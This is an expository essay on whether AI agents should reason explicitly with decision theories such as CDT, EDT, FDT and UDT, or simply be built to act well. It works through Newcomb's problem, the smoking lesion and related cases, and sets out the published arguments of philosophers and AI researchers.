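# Whether AI agents should reason explicitly in decision-theoretic terms or simply be built to act well

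## Choosing an outcome, applying a rule, and programming an agent

Decision theory is the study of which option an agent should rationally choose, given what it believes and wants. Mathematicians and economists developed it largely as a guide for people, who already have their own ways of making decisions. By contrast, an engineer building an artificial agent can use the theory to judge what the finished system does, to pick a rule for it to follow, or to decide what program to run on the machine. An answer to one of these problems does not automatically carry over to the others.

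### Expected utility and four decision rules

Most decision theory starts from expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. To score an act, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, which makes the score a weighted average, as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes it. A ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing scores $30, so an agent who cares only about money, and equally about every dollar, should prefer the ticket to a sure $25. (Dollars stand for utility in all the examples that follow.) As a formula:

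EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, supposing the act) × U(outcome)

The word "supposing" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that the probabilities in this sum depend on the option, and that this dependence can be read as causal or as merely evidential. The two readings usually give the same number. They differ when something in the world correlates with the agent's choice but is not caused by it, and the main rival theories calculate the sum differently in such cases.

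Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent should choose the act it expects to cause the best results. To evaluate an act, the agent imagines performing it, changes what the act would cause, and holds everything else fixed.

Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would lead her to expect the best results if she learned she had performed it. To evaluate an act, she imagines learning this and revises all her beliefs, including those about things she cannot influence. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) traces the difference between EDT and causal decision theory (CDT) to a single term. Let s be a hidden fact that the act does not affect. An agent following EDT weights the possible values of s by P(s | act), while one following CDT weights them by P(s). The rest of the calculation is identical.

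Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose *functional decision theory* (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An agent who follows FDT chooses as if she were fixing the output of the function that she and any predictor or copy of her compute. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe must agree on 6288 + 1048, although neither influences the other. A follower of FDT thinks of an accurate prediction of her choice in the same way, so she reasons that if her own reasoning came out differently, the prediction would too.

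*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai's forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A UDT agent follows the policy that looks best given its prior, before it has observed anything. Dai framed the problem from the start as one about software, asking readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code, and to consider what that code should be.

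### Outcomes, acts, policies and programs

A person who can choose an outcome directly, such as receiving $10 or $20, needs only a preference, and every rule above gives the same answer. More often, she can choose only an act whose result depends on facts she does not know, so she needs a rule for comparing uncertain prospects. A programmer chooses a program that will make decisions later, so she must settle in advance how it will respond to situations that neither she nor the machine has encountered.

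An agent's *policy* maps everything it might observe to what it would do. Its *program* is the concrete procedure that the machine runs. Many different programs can produce the same policy.

A delivery robot, for example, receives a forecast of "rain" or "dry" and must either cover its parcel or leave it bare. Covering the parcel reduces utility by 2 units because it takes time, and a soaked parcel reduces it by 10. The probability of rain is 0.8 after a "rain" forecast and 0.1 after a "dry" one. One program stores these numbers and calculates the expected loss from each action. After "rain", the expected loss is 8 for leaving the parcel bare and 2 for covering it, so the robot covers it. After "dry", the expected losses are 1 and 2, so the robot leaves it bare. Another program contains only the instruction to cover the parcel if the forecast is "rain" and otherwise leave it bare. The two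 robots behave identically, but an engineer would update them differently. If the loss from a soaked parcel rose to 30, she would change one number in the first program, and the robot would begin to cover its parcels after both forecasts. For the second program, she would have to work out the new policy herself and write it in.

*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes a later version of UDT. Before looking at any input, the algorithm computes the expected utility of every available mapping from inputs to outputs and picks the best one. When an input arrives, the algorithm looks up what that mapping prescribes. McAllister adds that an algorithm that remembers the chosen mapping need not calculate expected utility again. A machine that repeats the search at every input would therefore follow the same policy as one that stores the mapping in a table, but only the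 first would be using decision theory when it chooses.

Computer scientists drew the same line earlier. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), distinguish the agent function, an abstract mapping from sequences of percepts to actions, from the agent program that implements it. They judge an agent first by its behaviour, and leave open whether any thinking lies behind it. Their definition also has a consequence that is easy to overlook. The agent function covers every time step, and an agent that is still working out its move counts as taking a null action. Two programs that always reach the same verdict thus fail to share a policy if one of them reaches it a minute later. The robots above have the same policy only on the assumption that the arithmetic takes no time that matters. (The wish to count such costs led Russell and Subramanian to bounded optimality,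 the property of being the best program for a given machine in a given class of environments.)

These distinctions suggest dividing decision theories into theories of actions, policies and agents. A theory of actions is about which act is best for a given decision-maker, who is treated as separate from the rest of the world. In a theory of policies, the surroundings may also respond to what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so the whole mapping from situations to acts has to be evaluated together. A theory of agents is about what to build, and must account for the program's running time, the hardware, and anything in the environment that reacts to how the agent decides.

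Each of these simplifies the next. A theory of actions is enough when the world responds only to the agent's moves. Everitt and colleagues call this assumption dualistic and find it accurate for a program that plays chess or Go. A theory of policies is enough when others can predict what the agent will do but don't care how it decides. If they do care, only a theory of agents is general enough, but the best agent to build may depend on details of the machine and its surroundings that no short formula captures.

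Not every familiar decision rule fits neatly into one of these classes. Everitt and colleagues extended the rules from single choices to sequences of choices and found one natural version of CDT but two of EDT, because an agent who treats her own conduct as evidence can update on either her next action or her entire policy. Yudkowsky and Soares write FDT as a rule for acts but mention that they prefer a formulation that ranks policies. The question "Which decision theory is right?" is therefore incomplete until we say what the theory is supposed to rank.

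### Newcomb's problem at each level

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99% of the time forecasts the choice. She puts the million in box B if and only if she expects the agent to take only that box. When the agent chooses, the contents are already fixed. A *Newcomb-like problem* is any problem in which something, such as a prediction or a copy's choice, correlates with the agent's choice without being caused by it.

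If the agent could choose among outcomes, the problem would be trivial. The four possible results are $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, and anyone who wants money would pick the largest. But the agent controls only how many boxes she takes, and she gets $1,001,000 only if she takes both in one of the rare cases where the predictor wrongly expected her to take one.

As a choice among acts it divides the rules. Under EDT, one-boxing is strong evidence of a full box and two-boxing strong evidence of an empty one:

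- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Under CDT, the probability p that the box is full must be the same for both acts, since neither act affects it. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is and whatever the box holds. A follower of CDT therefore takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000, because the predictor foresaw her choice. FDT gives the same two figures as EDT, but by different reasoning. A follower of FDT supposes that her decision function has a different output and lets the prediction change with it.

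Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or two. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected value under EDT if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the problem does not require a nearly infallible predictor. Everitt and colleagues argue that weaker versions of the problem are common, as when an employer predicts whether an employee is trustworthy. They also argue that AI systems could face more accurate predictors, since a predictor may have access to their source code.

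In this version the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing, so a policy amounts to a single act. The two come apart in a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, in which box B is transparent as well. The predictor fills it if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind *upon seeing both boxes full*. A policy now has two entries, one for a full box B and one for an empty one. If the predictor errs 1% of the time in either direction, the four possible policies have the following values before she makes her prediction:

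| On seeing box B full | On seeing box B empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| take B only | take both | $990,010 |
| take B only | take B only | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take B only | $10,010 |

An agent who stands before two full boxes and applies CDT or EDT to her act takes both, since she can see the million and gains another $1,000 by taking the second box. UDT prescribes leaving the $1,000 because the best policy, judged from the prior, includes that response, and FDT gives the same prescription. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that most people think it rational to take both boxes here. Both sides can accept the table and still disagree about whether a policy's value, calculated before the agent saw the boxes, gives her any reason to follow that policy afterward.

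The engineer must write the program for a machine that will face the original problem, and the predictor will examine the machine before filling box B. Even if she accepts CDT without reservation, she will build a one-boxer, because her own act is to install the program, and that act comes before the prediction and influences it. By CDT's standard, a one-boxing program is worth $990,000 to her and a two-boxing program $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a contract instead of a machine, arguing that a follower of CDT who could bind herself to one-box before the prediction would do so at once. Followers of CDT and EDT therefore agree about what to build, even though they disagree about what to do in front of the boxes.

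The argument depends on when the prediction is made. If the predictor filled the box before the engineer began writing the agent, the predictor must have predicted what the engineer would do. The engineer is then in Newcomb's problem herself and, if she follows CDT, will build an agent that two-boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same asymmetry in an agent that can rewrite itself, which according to CDT should stop using CDT for future problems of this kind but keep using it for any already under way.

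It also does not follow that an engineer should build machines that treat every correlation as a way to influence outcomes. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. A follower of EDT refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A follower of CDT smokes, and she would also turn down a contract that bound her never to smoke, since signing it would not lower her risk of cancer. Unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who examines the agent and responds to what she finds, the lesion does not depend on how the agent is built. An engineer who accepts CDT would therefore gain nothing by building a machine that refrains.

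### Explicit reasoning and behaviour that coincides with it

The engineer calculates that she should build a one-boxer, but this leaves open how the agent should choose. She could install a single instruction, "take box B only", or a program that estimates probabilities and applies EDT or FDT. All three designs earn $990,000 on average because, as Yudkowsky and Soares stress, the predictor fills the box based on the choice it predicts, not on how the agent reaches that choice. The designs behave differently on other problems. The single instruction is useless outside Newcomb's problem, and the EDT program gives up smoking because smoking is evidence of a lesion, even though quitting cannot affect whether it has the lesion.

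A system engages in *explicit decision-theoretic reasoning* when, as it runs, it represents its options and their possible outcomes and probabilities, compares the options by a stated decision rule, and chooses on the basis of that comparison. Only the calculating robot does this, although the robot with one instruction behaves the same way. An engineer may use expected utility to design a machine that never computes it, and such a machine does not meet the definition. A system that writes out a calculation after reaching its answer by other means has only described such reasoning.

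An agent can reason explicitly without reasoning exactly. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the agent's model of the world to be a full probability distribution or an approximate one stored in a neural network, and they compare the hypothetical scenarios it constructs from that model to notes on scratch paper. They also grant that solving their equations over every belief and possible action of a real agent would be intractable. Any explicit reasoner that someone builds will therefore approximate, and it may well reason explicitly about some decisions and use stored responses for others.

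The same authors point out that the formula for a decision rule can be read in several ways: as a constraint on the probabilities used in the calculation, as advice about what the agent needs to model and how to construct the hypotheticals, or as a step-by-step procedure for a person to follow or a programmer to implement. Much of the disagreement about AI agents comes from switching between these readings. Someone who shows that good choices maximise expected utility in a certain sense has offered a criterion of rightness, which is a claim about what makes a decision rational whether or not anyone reasons with it. They have not yet shown that a machine should use the formula as its decision procedure. Conversely, a machine that makes the choices a rule recommends in every case its builders have tried may be following the rule, or it may have a policy that agrees with the rule only in those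 cases.

The question is whether an AI agent should itself calculate with probabilities, utilities and a decision rule, or should behave as a good decision-maker would, whatever its internal workings. If two programs with the same policy always had the same results, choosing between them would be an engineering decision about which is easier to build, takes less compute to run and is simpler to check. That assumption holds in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, but it would fail if a predictor rewarded or punished agents for the reasoning behind their choices.

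## The view that judging decisions and designing agents are separate tasks

An engineer who accepts CDT takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, yet she builds a machine that takes only one. Many philosophers see no inconsistency in this because they understand a decision theory as a criterion of rightness. Such a criterion can be true even if no person or machine ought to use it as a *decision procedure*, the process by which an agent makes decisions.

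### The distinction in ethics

The distinction comes from debates about utilitarianism. According to act utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing. Critics objected that nobody can calculate the effects of every act, and that people who tried would waste time, make mistakes and bias the results in their own favour. The philosopher R. Eugene Bales answered in 1971 that an account of what makes acts right need not supply a usable method for finding them. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) illustrates the point with chess. Checkmate decides who wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will do badly. She needs rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early.

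Peter Railton developed the idea in 1984 by describing a "sophisticated consequentialist", who wants to lead the life with the best consequences but is not committed to any particular way of making decisions. Such a man visits his wife because he misses her, without first working out whether the fare would do more good as a donation. A spouse who acts from affection may well do more good over a lifetime than one who calculates. Railton added the condition that the man would change his way of life if he came to believe it was not morally defensible, so the criterion still constrains his habits even though he rarely consults it.

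Derek Parfit went further in the first part of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He borrowed a case from the economist Thomas Schelling in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. Threats no longer move him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is not. Parfit concluded that a theory of rationality can tell people to make themselves act irrationally by its own standard, and that this does not refute it. A theory is *self-effacing* if, by its own standard, it recommends not being followed as a decision procedure. (Parfit kept the word for theories that recommend believing some other theory, which is a stronger condition.)

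The robbery is a better parallel to Newcomb's problem than the marriage. A husband who could calculate instantly and without bias might have less reason to avoid calculating. But the man with the safe gains from the drug however well he reasons, because the robber responds to what he is disposed to do. CDT is self-effacing for the same reason. Faster hardware would not help a machine that two-boxes, since the predictor would still foresee its choice.

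### From a claim about acts to a choice of program

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, applied the distinction to AI in a 2019 online discussion with researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He introduced the label R_CDT for the claim that a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value, and P_CDT for a procedure that takes only actions that are rational under R_CDT. Garfinkel suggested that philosophers who defend "CDT" usually mean R_CDT, while people who work on AI safety usually mean P_CDT. Someone who accepts R_CDT need not want anyone to build P_CDT, and in many cases has reason to oppose building it.

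The argument runs as follows:

1. A decision is rational if and only if it can be expected to cause the best results.
2. Choosing which program to install in a machine is a decision.
3. It is therefore rational to install the program whose installation can be expected to cause the best results.
4. For some machines, installing P_CDT can be expected to cause worse results than installing some other program.
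5. For those machines it is rational to install the other program, even if the machine will sometimes make decisions that are irrational by the standard in the first step.

The fourth step is true in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examines the machine after the engineer has built it. More ordinary facts can also support it, such as the resources that computation uses or people's distrust of someone who weighs up every promise before keeping it. Followers of other theories can make the same argument with their own criterion in the first line.

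The argument leaves open whether the machine should reason explicitly. Explicit reasoning is a design feature, which the builder should include if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. In the delivery robot example, suppose that "rain" and "dry" forecasts are equally common. With a loss of 10 for a soaked parcel, the right policy loses 2 units after "rain" and 1 after "dry", or 1.5 on average. Suppose also that calculating delays each delivery, which adds a loss of 0.1. The robot with a fixed instruction then loses 1.5 per delivery and the one that calculates loses 1.6. But if the loss from a soaked parcel rises to 30 and nobody rewrites the instruction, the first robot loses 2.5 on average, while the second, which has the new figure, covers every parcel and loses 2.1. The engineer should install the calculation if she thinks the chance of such a change is above 20%, and she uses expected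 utility to decide this whichever robot she builds.

MacAskill expects the best program for an AI to be "far messier" than CDT, EDT or FDT, and to depend on the machine's computing resources and on particular facts about the world. He writes that his own brain could not run any of these theories at every moment, so he relies on rough heuristics. Even when he does calculate an expected value, he leaves out most of the possible actions and states of the world, because including them would take years.

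MacAskill proposes what he calls global expected utility theory, under which the right act, rule, character or anything else is the one that maximises expected utility. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A follower of the causal version of MacAskill's theory can hold both that defecting is the right act and that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. The second claim is true if, for example, other people can recognise a cooperator and offer her more chances to cooperate.

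However, the builder must actually give up control of the decision. Suppose the engineer has a switch that makes her one-boxing machine take both boxes. By R_CDT she should press it, since the contents of the boxes are already fixed and she gains another $1,000. A predictor who examines her as well as the machine will expect this and leave box B empty. To get the benefit of a one-boxer, she has to remove the switch before the prediction or become someone who would not use it. A builder who keeps control of her machine therefore cannot ignore the theory of acts when she designs it, because her own later acts are part of the system that others predict.

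### Whether the two sides are asking different questions

MacAskill uses the distinction to criticise FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the theory mainly by arguing that agents who follow it get more utility, which is a claim about decision procedures. But philosophers propose CDT and EDT as criteria for assessing acts directly. MacAskill concludes that FDT is "not playing the same game" and that comparing the three as rivals makes little sense. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) states that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not about how to program an AI. One reader replied that this settles the question by definition.

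Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had earlier given a friendlier version of the same diagnosis. He separates two disputes that people often treat as one. The first is between CDT and EDT, and he thinks people on all sides are uncertain about it. The second is about *updatelessness*, UDT's requirement to follow the policy that looked best before any observation. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (Elias Schmied, 2026) quotes Christiano's view that much of the second dispute is semantic, because the two communities want to know different things and use words like "right" differently.

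Christiano's example is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver will take a man stranded in the desert to town only if he predicts that the man will pay him once they arrive. In town, the man is safe and paying only costs him money. A causal decision theorist may call paying irrational, but she would agree that the man should have made himself into someone who pays, and she would not build a machine that refuses. Christiano thinks the view that an AI should use CDT would be untenable, although he grants that philosophers have not thought much about that question. Garfinkel, who was sympathetic to CDT, reported that neither he nor the few like-minded people he knew wanted to build systems that consistently act on it. This gives Christiano's guess some support, but only from a handful of people.

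If Christiano is right, much of the disagreement should end once each side states which question it is answering. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran takes this position in a comment on Schmied's essay. He thinks CDT is correct about acts and FDT is correct about algorithms, and that Newcomb's problem just shows that the rational algorithm does not always produce the rational act. He sees the same conflict between act utilitarianism and rule utilitarianism.

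But defenders of FDT mostly reject this attempt at reconciliation. Yudkowsky replied to Easwaran that FDT treats the algorithm as fixed and the agent as working out what its output will be. Schmied also disagreed with Easwaran, arguing that proponents of FDT do claim that the act that looks irrational at the time is the correct one. Rob Bensinger, who then worked at MIRI, had made a similar point to Garfinkel in 2019, writing that MIRI's researchers cared mainly about the criterion of rightness and studied algorithms to understand good reasoning. They did not mind if an AI came to reason correctly without being designed to, provided that the system was safe and reliable. The distinction between judging decisions and designing agents therefore cannot remove the disagreement about which acts are correct.

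Schmied suggests that a person can commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and that the study of this commitment could be called "commitment theory". It would cover how people can make their future selves irrational in useful ways, and would leave open which choices are rational. A reader of the essay objected that this gives up the word "rational" too early, before anyone has ruled out a more elegant account of rationality that doesn't need to separate judging decisions from designing agents. Schmied does not prefer this framing. He thinks it will persuade more people but ultimately fails, because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions it sets aside.

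Garfinkel tried to locate the remaining disagreement by writing out how one might argue from agents' success that R_CDT is false. The argument's premises are that agents who follow P_CDT earn less over their lifetimes than agents who follow certain other procedures, and that agents should follow whichever procedure earns them the most. It follows that they should not follow P_CDT, but this counts against R_CDT only if one also assumes that a true criterion is never self-effacing, which Garfinkel calls "No Self-Effacement". Chrisoula Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys similar arguments, which move from the benefits of a deliberative procedure to the conclusion that it is rational to act on it even against one's present preferences.

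Garfinkel finds the assumption weak. Few ethicists think utilitarianism is false merely because utilitarians do more good by following other rules, and he sees no reason to be stricter with decision theory. He also has a stronger opposing intuition, that it cannot be rational to do something one knows will make things worse, and MacAskill's Bomb case makes that intuition vivid. He admits that he can ultimately appeal only to intuition. The comparison with ethics shows that someone can coherently accept R_CDT while refusing ever to build P_CDT, but it gives no independent reason to believe R_CDT.

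Bensinger asked how a supporter of R_CDT who ends up recommending that everyone behave as FDT prescribes differs from someone who accepts FDT at both levels. He also asked why a principle should carry weight if it does not help people get anything else they want. Garfinkel answered the first question by denying that the recommendations coincide. What R_CDT recommends depends on who is choosing and when. Suppose an engineer is about to build twin machines that will meet in a prisoner's dilemma. Under R_CDT, she should make both of them cooperate, because she causes what both will do. But if one of the twins already exists and is considering whether to change its own procedure, it should arrange to defect, because the change would not affect the other twin.

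### Decision theory as a tool for explanation

Garfinkel and MacAskill still treat decision theory as a standard for judging acts. Brian Weatherson, in *The End of Decision Theory*, rejects that too. In his view, the theory describes how a certain kind of idealised decider actually decides, and it is meant to help explain real-world behaviour. In the abstract of a 2024 talk, he describes this decider as a person with our information and preferences but without our computational limits.

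An economist might explain why shops raise the price of umbrellas in wet weather by supposing that shopkeepers calculate the most profitable price. This can be a good explanation even if no shopkeeper does the calculation, as long as the details the economist leaves out are too small to matter. But it would be a mistake to advise real shopkeepers to imitate the idealised one, who never needs to check her arithmetic, copy a competitor or stop deliberating in time to open the shop. Weatherson warns against imitating ideal deciders in general, because much of what they do makes sense only because of the ways they differ from us.

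The warning applies to machines as well. The idealisation ignores limits on computing power, so a proof that an ideal decider would calculate is no reason for a robot with a small processor to do so. Weatherson's view also undercuts the first step of the argument for building whatever has the best effects, since that step uses decision theory to judge the builder's choice. The builder can still prefer the program with the best effects, but she has to defend that preference another way. She may find decision theory more useful for predicting the behaviour of the people and firms that deal with her machine.

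### Whether rival criteria recommend the same machines

Garfinkel first suggested that the choice between criteria might hardly matter to engineers, because one should normally build machines that one-box whether one accepts CDT, EDT or UDT. He therefore saw little urgency for people who work on AI safety to engage with the academic debate.

Later in the same discussion he became less sure. He still thought the theories agreed about one-boxing and about an engineer who builds both twins, but he suspected they might diverge over cooperation between agents whose choices are correlated even though neither influences the other. He wasn't sure in which cases this would happen.

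It is not hard to construct one. Two engineers who have never met each build a machine, and the machines will play a single prisoner's dilemma without being able to inspect each other. Each engineer receives $2,000 if both machines cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, its builder receives $3,000 and the other nothing. The engineers have had the same training, and each thinks it 90% likely that the other will choose the same design as she does. An engineer who accepts CDT reasons that she cannot affect the other machine, and that a defector earns her $1,000 more whatever the other one does. She builds a defector. An engineer who accepts EDT treats her own design as evidence about the other:

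- cooperating machine: 0.9 × $2,000 = $1,800
- defecting machine: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $3,000 = $1,200

She builds an agent that cooperates. An engineer who accepts FDT would agree with her if the two designs match because both engineers reason the same way, but not if the match is only a statistical regularity. Agreement about Newcomb's problem does not help, because the engineers themselves face a Newcomb-like problem when they choose a design.

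The criteria can also give different verdicts because of what the builder already knows. Schmied discusses counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. In a common version, the predictor asks the agent for $100 if the coin lands tails, and pays the agent $10,000 if it lands heads, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Suppose an engineer learns that the coin has landed tails before she builds the machine that will answer the predictor. Under MacAskill's global version of CDT, she should build a machine that refuses, since one that pays can only lose her $100. Under UDT, she should build one that pays, because paying is the best policy judged from her prior. Schmied counts this against MacAskill's proposal, though someone who thinks the news about the coin ought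 to matter will count it in favour.

Another commenter on Schmied's essay suggested that correlations between builders could matter on a very large scale. The commenter noted that EDT may give people a reason to cooperate with distant civilisations they can never contact, because similar minds there will make similar choices, whereas CDT and the commitments it recommends do not. The commenter concluded that the old academic dispute between the two theories may have larger consequences than the newer one about updatelessness. Schmied replied that CDT would give the same advice if its followers also considered what would be true had their reasoning produced a different output. That revision brings CDT close to FDT, so the reply does not show that the original criteria agree.

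Garfinkel still thought, tentatively, that the criteria differ little in practice about what to build. This view is most plausible when a single engineer builds a machine that predictors will examine after she has finished. It is weakest when separate teams use similar reasoning to design machines that then have to deal with one another.

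## The view that the best rule is the one whose users do best

Defenders of the *success-first view* hold that a decision rule is rational to the extent that agents who use it do well. An engineer who accepts CDT can build a one-boxer and still think that one-boxing is irrational, but they regard this combination as a mistake. They argue that if she has good reason to put a rule into her machine, she has the same reason to follow it herself, so evaluating decisions and designing agents to make them are the same task.

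Bensinger, in his exchange with Garfinkel, argued for this view by comparing decisions with arithmetic. People and calculators add by different methods, but the same rules determine whether either has the sum right. Likewise, he argued, moving a decision process from a brain to a chip doesn't change whether it works correctly. He also saw no deep difference between a person who delegates to an AI, an AI that builds a second AI, and a person who changes her habits and so delegates to her future self. If someone could copy brains into computers, a causal decision theorist might well face a copy of herself in a prisoner's dilemma, and she would lose money by following her theory's advice to defect.

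Garfinkel agreed that brains and machines should be judged by the same standard, but he doubted that this standard is success. The success-first view therefore needs a further argument.

### Dispositions, resolutions and strategies

Most decision theorists apply the word "rational" primarily to choices. According to a review of the collection *Newcomb's Problem*, this view appears in most of the chapters, while Chrisoula Andreou and Preston Greene explore the rival idea that rationality belongs primarily to dispositions to choose. Greene had already set out to question the assumption that an agent should privilege her perspective at the time of decision in his dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013).

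The rival view predates the debate about AI. David Gauthier proposed in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a disposition is rational if and only if an agent who has it can expect her choices to bring her at least as much utility as they would under any other disposition. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, restates this as a rule that an agent should carry out a plan if following it maximised expected utility at some earlier time. In Newcomb's problem, the rule's recommendation depends on which earlier time one picks, and Gauthier's proposal doesn't settle that. The best plan is to take one box if the time is before the prediction, and both boxes if it is after.

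Gauthier narrowed the proposal in 1993, holding that an agent should stick to a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. Parfit's hitchhiker still pays his driver under this rule, because without the plan to pay he would have stayed in the desert. But if an agent's threat fails, and carrying it out would leave her worse off than if she had never made it, then under this rule she should not carry it out. Greene points out that the later theory therefore does badly in problems where the outcome depends on threats.

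In Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the relevant time is when the agent makes a resolution. A "resolute chooser" works out the best plan, resolves to follow it, and later does so. If she hears about Newcomb's predictor in advance, she resolves to take one box and gets the million. But in the usual story, she learns of the prediction only when she is standing in front of the boxes. She has made no resolution, so she takes both and does no better than a follower of CDT.

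Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory (2010) does not require advance notice. It tells the agent to do what she *would have* bound herself to do. She considers comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem she could face, and evaluates them by her initial credences (ic), the probabilities she would assign before receiving any evidence:

CoEU(strategy) = sum over possible worlds of ic(world, supposing the strategy) × U(world)

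This closely resembles UDT. It also leaves open whether to read "supposing" causally or evidentially, and Greene argues that neither reading works. He wants a success-first theory to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. The evidential reading recommends against smoking. The causal reading recommends smoking but has trouble with Newcomb's problem, because the best strategy depends on whether the prediction has already been made, and an agent stripped of all evidence doesn't know the date.

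Let q be her initial probability that the prediction has not yet been made, and suppose the predictor hardly ever errs. A one-boxing strategy gains her $999,000 if the prediction is yet to be made and costs her $1,000 if it isn't, so it is the better strategy only if q × $999,000 exceeds (1 − q) × $1,000, that is, if q is above 0.001. Greene objects that such probabilities seem impossible to specify. Even if we could specify them, the theory's advice would change with the date of the prediction, although one-boxers would still end up richer than two-boxers. He suggests that FDT might avoid the difficulty, since its followers ask what their decision function outputs and don't need to know whether the prediction has been made.

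### Experiments on decision theories

Greene also offers a general method for testing such theories. A decision theorist can imagine agents who have the same abilities, beliefs and luck but follow different decision theories, and compare how they fare on average, much as a pharmacist compares drugs by giving them to similar patients.

He takes inspiration from Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, so it recommends picking at random, which wins half the time. In practice a large majority of people say heads, and they win more often. Schelling concluded that if people must use some rule to beat chance, the best rule anyone can find is rational, whatever its justification.

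An experimenter could study Newcomb's problem in two ways. If she varies the act and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, everyone who takes both boxes ends up $1,000 richer than if they had taken one. If she varies the agents' decision theory, starting before the prediction, those whose theory recommends one-boxing usually get $1,000,000 and the others usually get $1,000. Both experiments measure causal effects. Greene concludes that one-boxers need not give up causal reasoning, and that they disagree with two-boxers about which experiment shows what is rational.

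Either experiment requires some care about beliefs. In Nozick's original story, the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor, but nothing follows from her confidence about who actually gets rich. To conclude that one-boxers do better, we have to add that her beliefs are accurate. Greene makes this a general condition, on the ground that it would be absurd to blame a flu treatment for failing patients who only think they have the flu. (He also gives the agents unlimited time to calculate, and sets aside problems that reward or punish them for the theory they use.)

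Greene varies theories instead of acts because he finds it odd to treat an agent's rationality as one more thing that holds her back, alongside false beliefs and bad luck. He thinks that when everything else is equal, the agents who do best should count as the most rational. He rejects the common reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards a predicted choice of one box, and it takes a separate argument to show that this choice is irrational. But he allows that a two-boxer can accept that rational agents end up poorer. His argument therefore makes the success-first view attractive without showing that the two-boxer is mistaken.

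### The claim that FDT agents do better

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for functional decision theory (FDT) mainly on the grounds that agents who follow it do well. Earlier philosophers had argued that a consistent agent must either take two boxes in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem, as causal decision theory (CDT) recommends, or take one box and not smoke, as evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends. An agent who follows FDT takes one box, because the predictor models how she decides, but still smokes, because the lesion doesn't depend on how she decides.

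The smoking lesion problem shows how this affects the score. Yudkowsky and Soares make smoking worth $1,000 and escaping cancer worth $1,000,000, and give people a 99% chance of cancer with the lesion and 1% without it. Suppose that half of all agents have the lesion, whatever theory they follow. Their average chance of escaping cancer is then 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.5, so refraining is worth $500,000 and smoking $501,000. With the earlier figures for Newcomb's problem and Drescher's transparent version, the average results are:

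| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Transparent version | $11,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 |
| Smoking lesion | $501,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

FDT comes first or ties for first in every row. Yudkowsky and Soares add that everyone should be pleased to learn that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

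MacAskill replies in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that his hopes for a daughter would depend on the world she lives in and on what he knows about it. If long-dead predictors had filled her boxes, he would hope that she took only one when he didn't know what was inside, but both when he knew and she didn't. He also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never say at what point they calculate the expected utility by which FDT is supposed to do best, since each theory does best by its own way of calculating.

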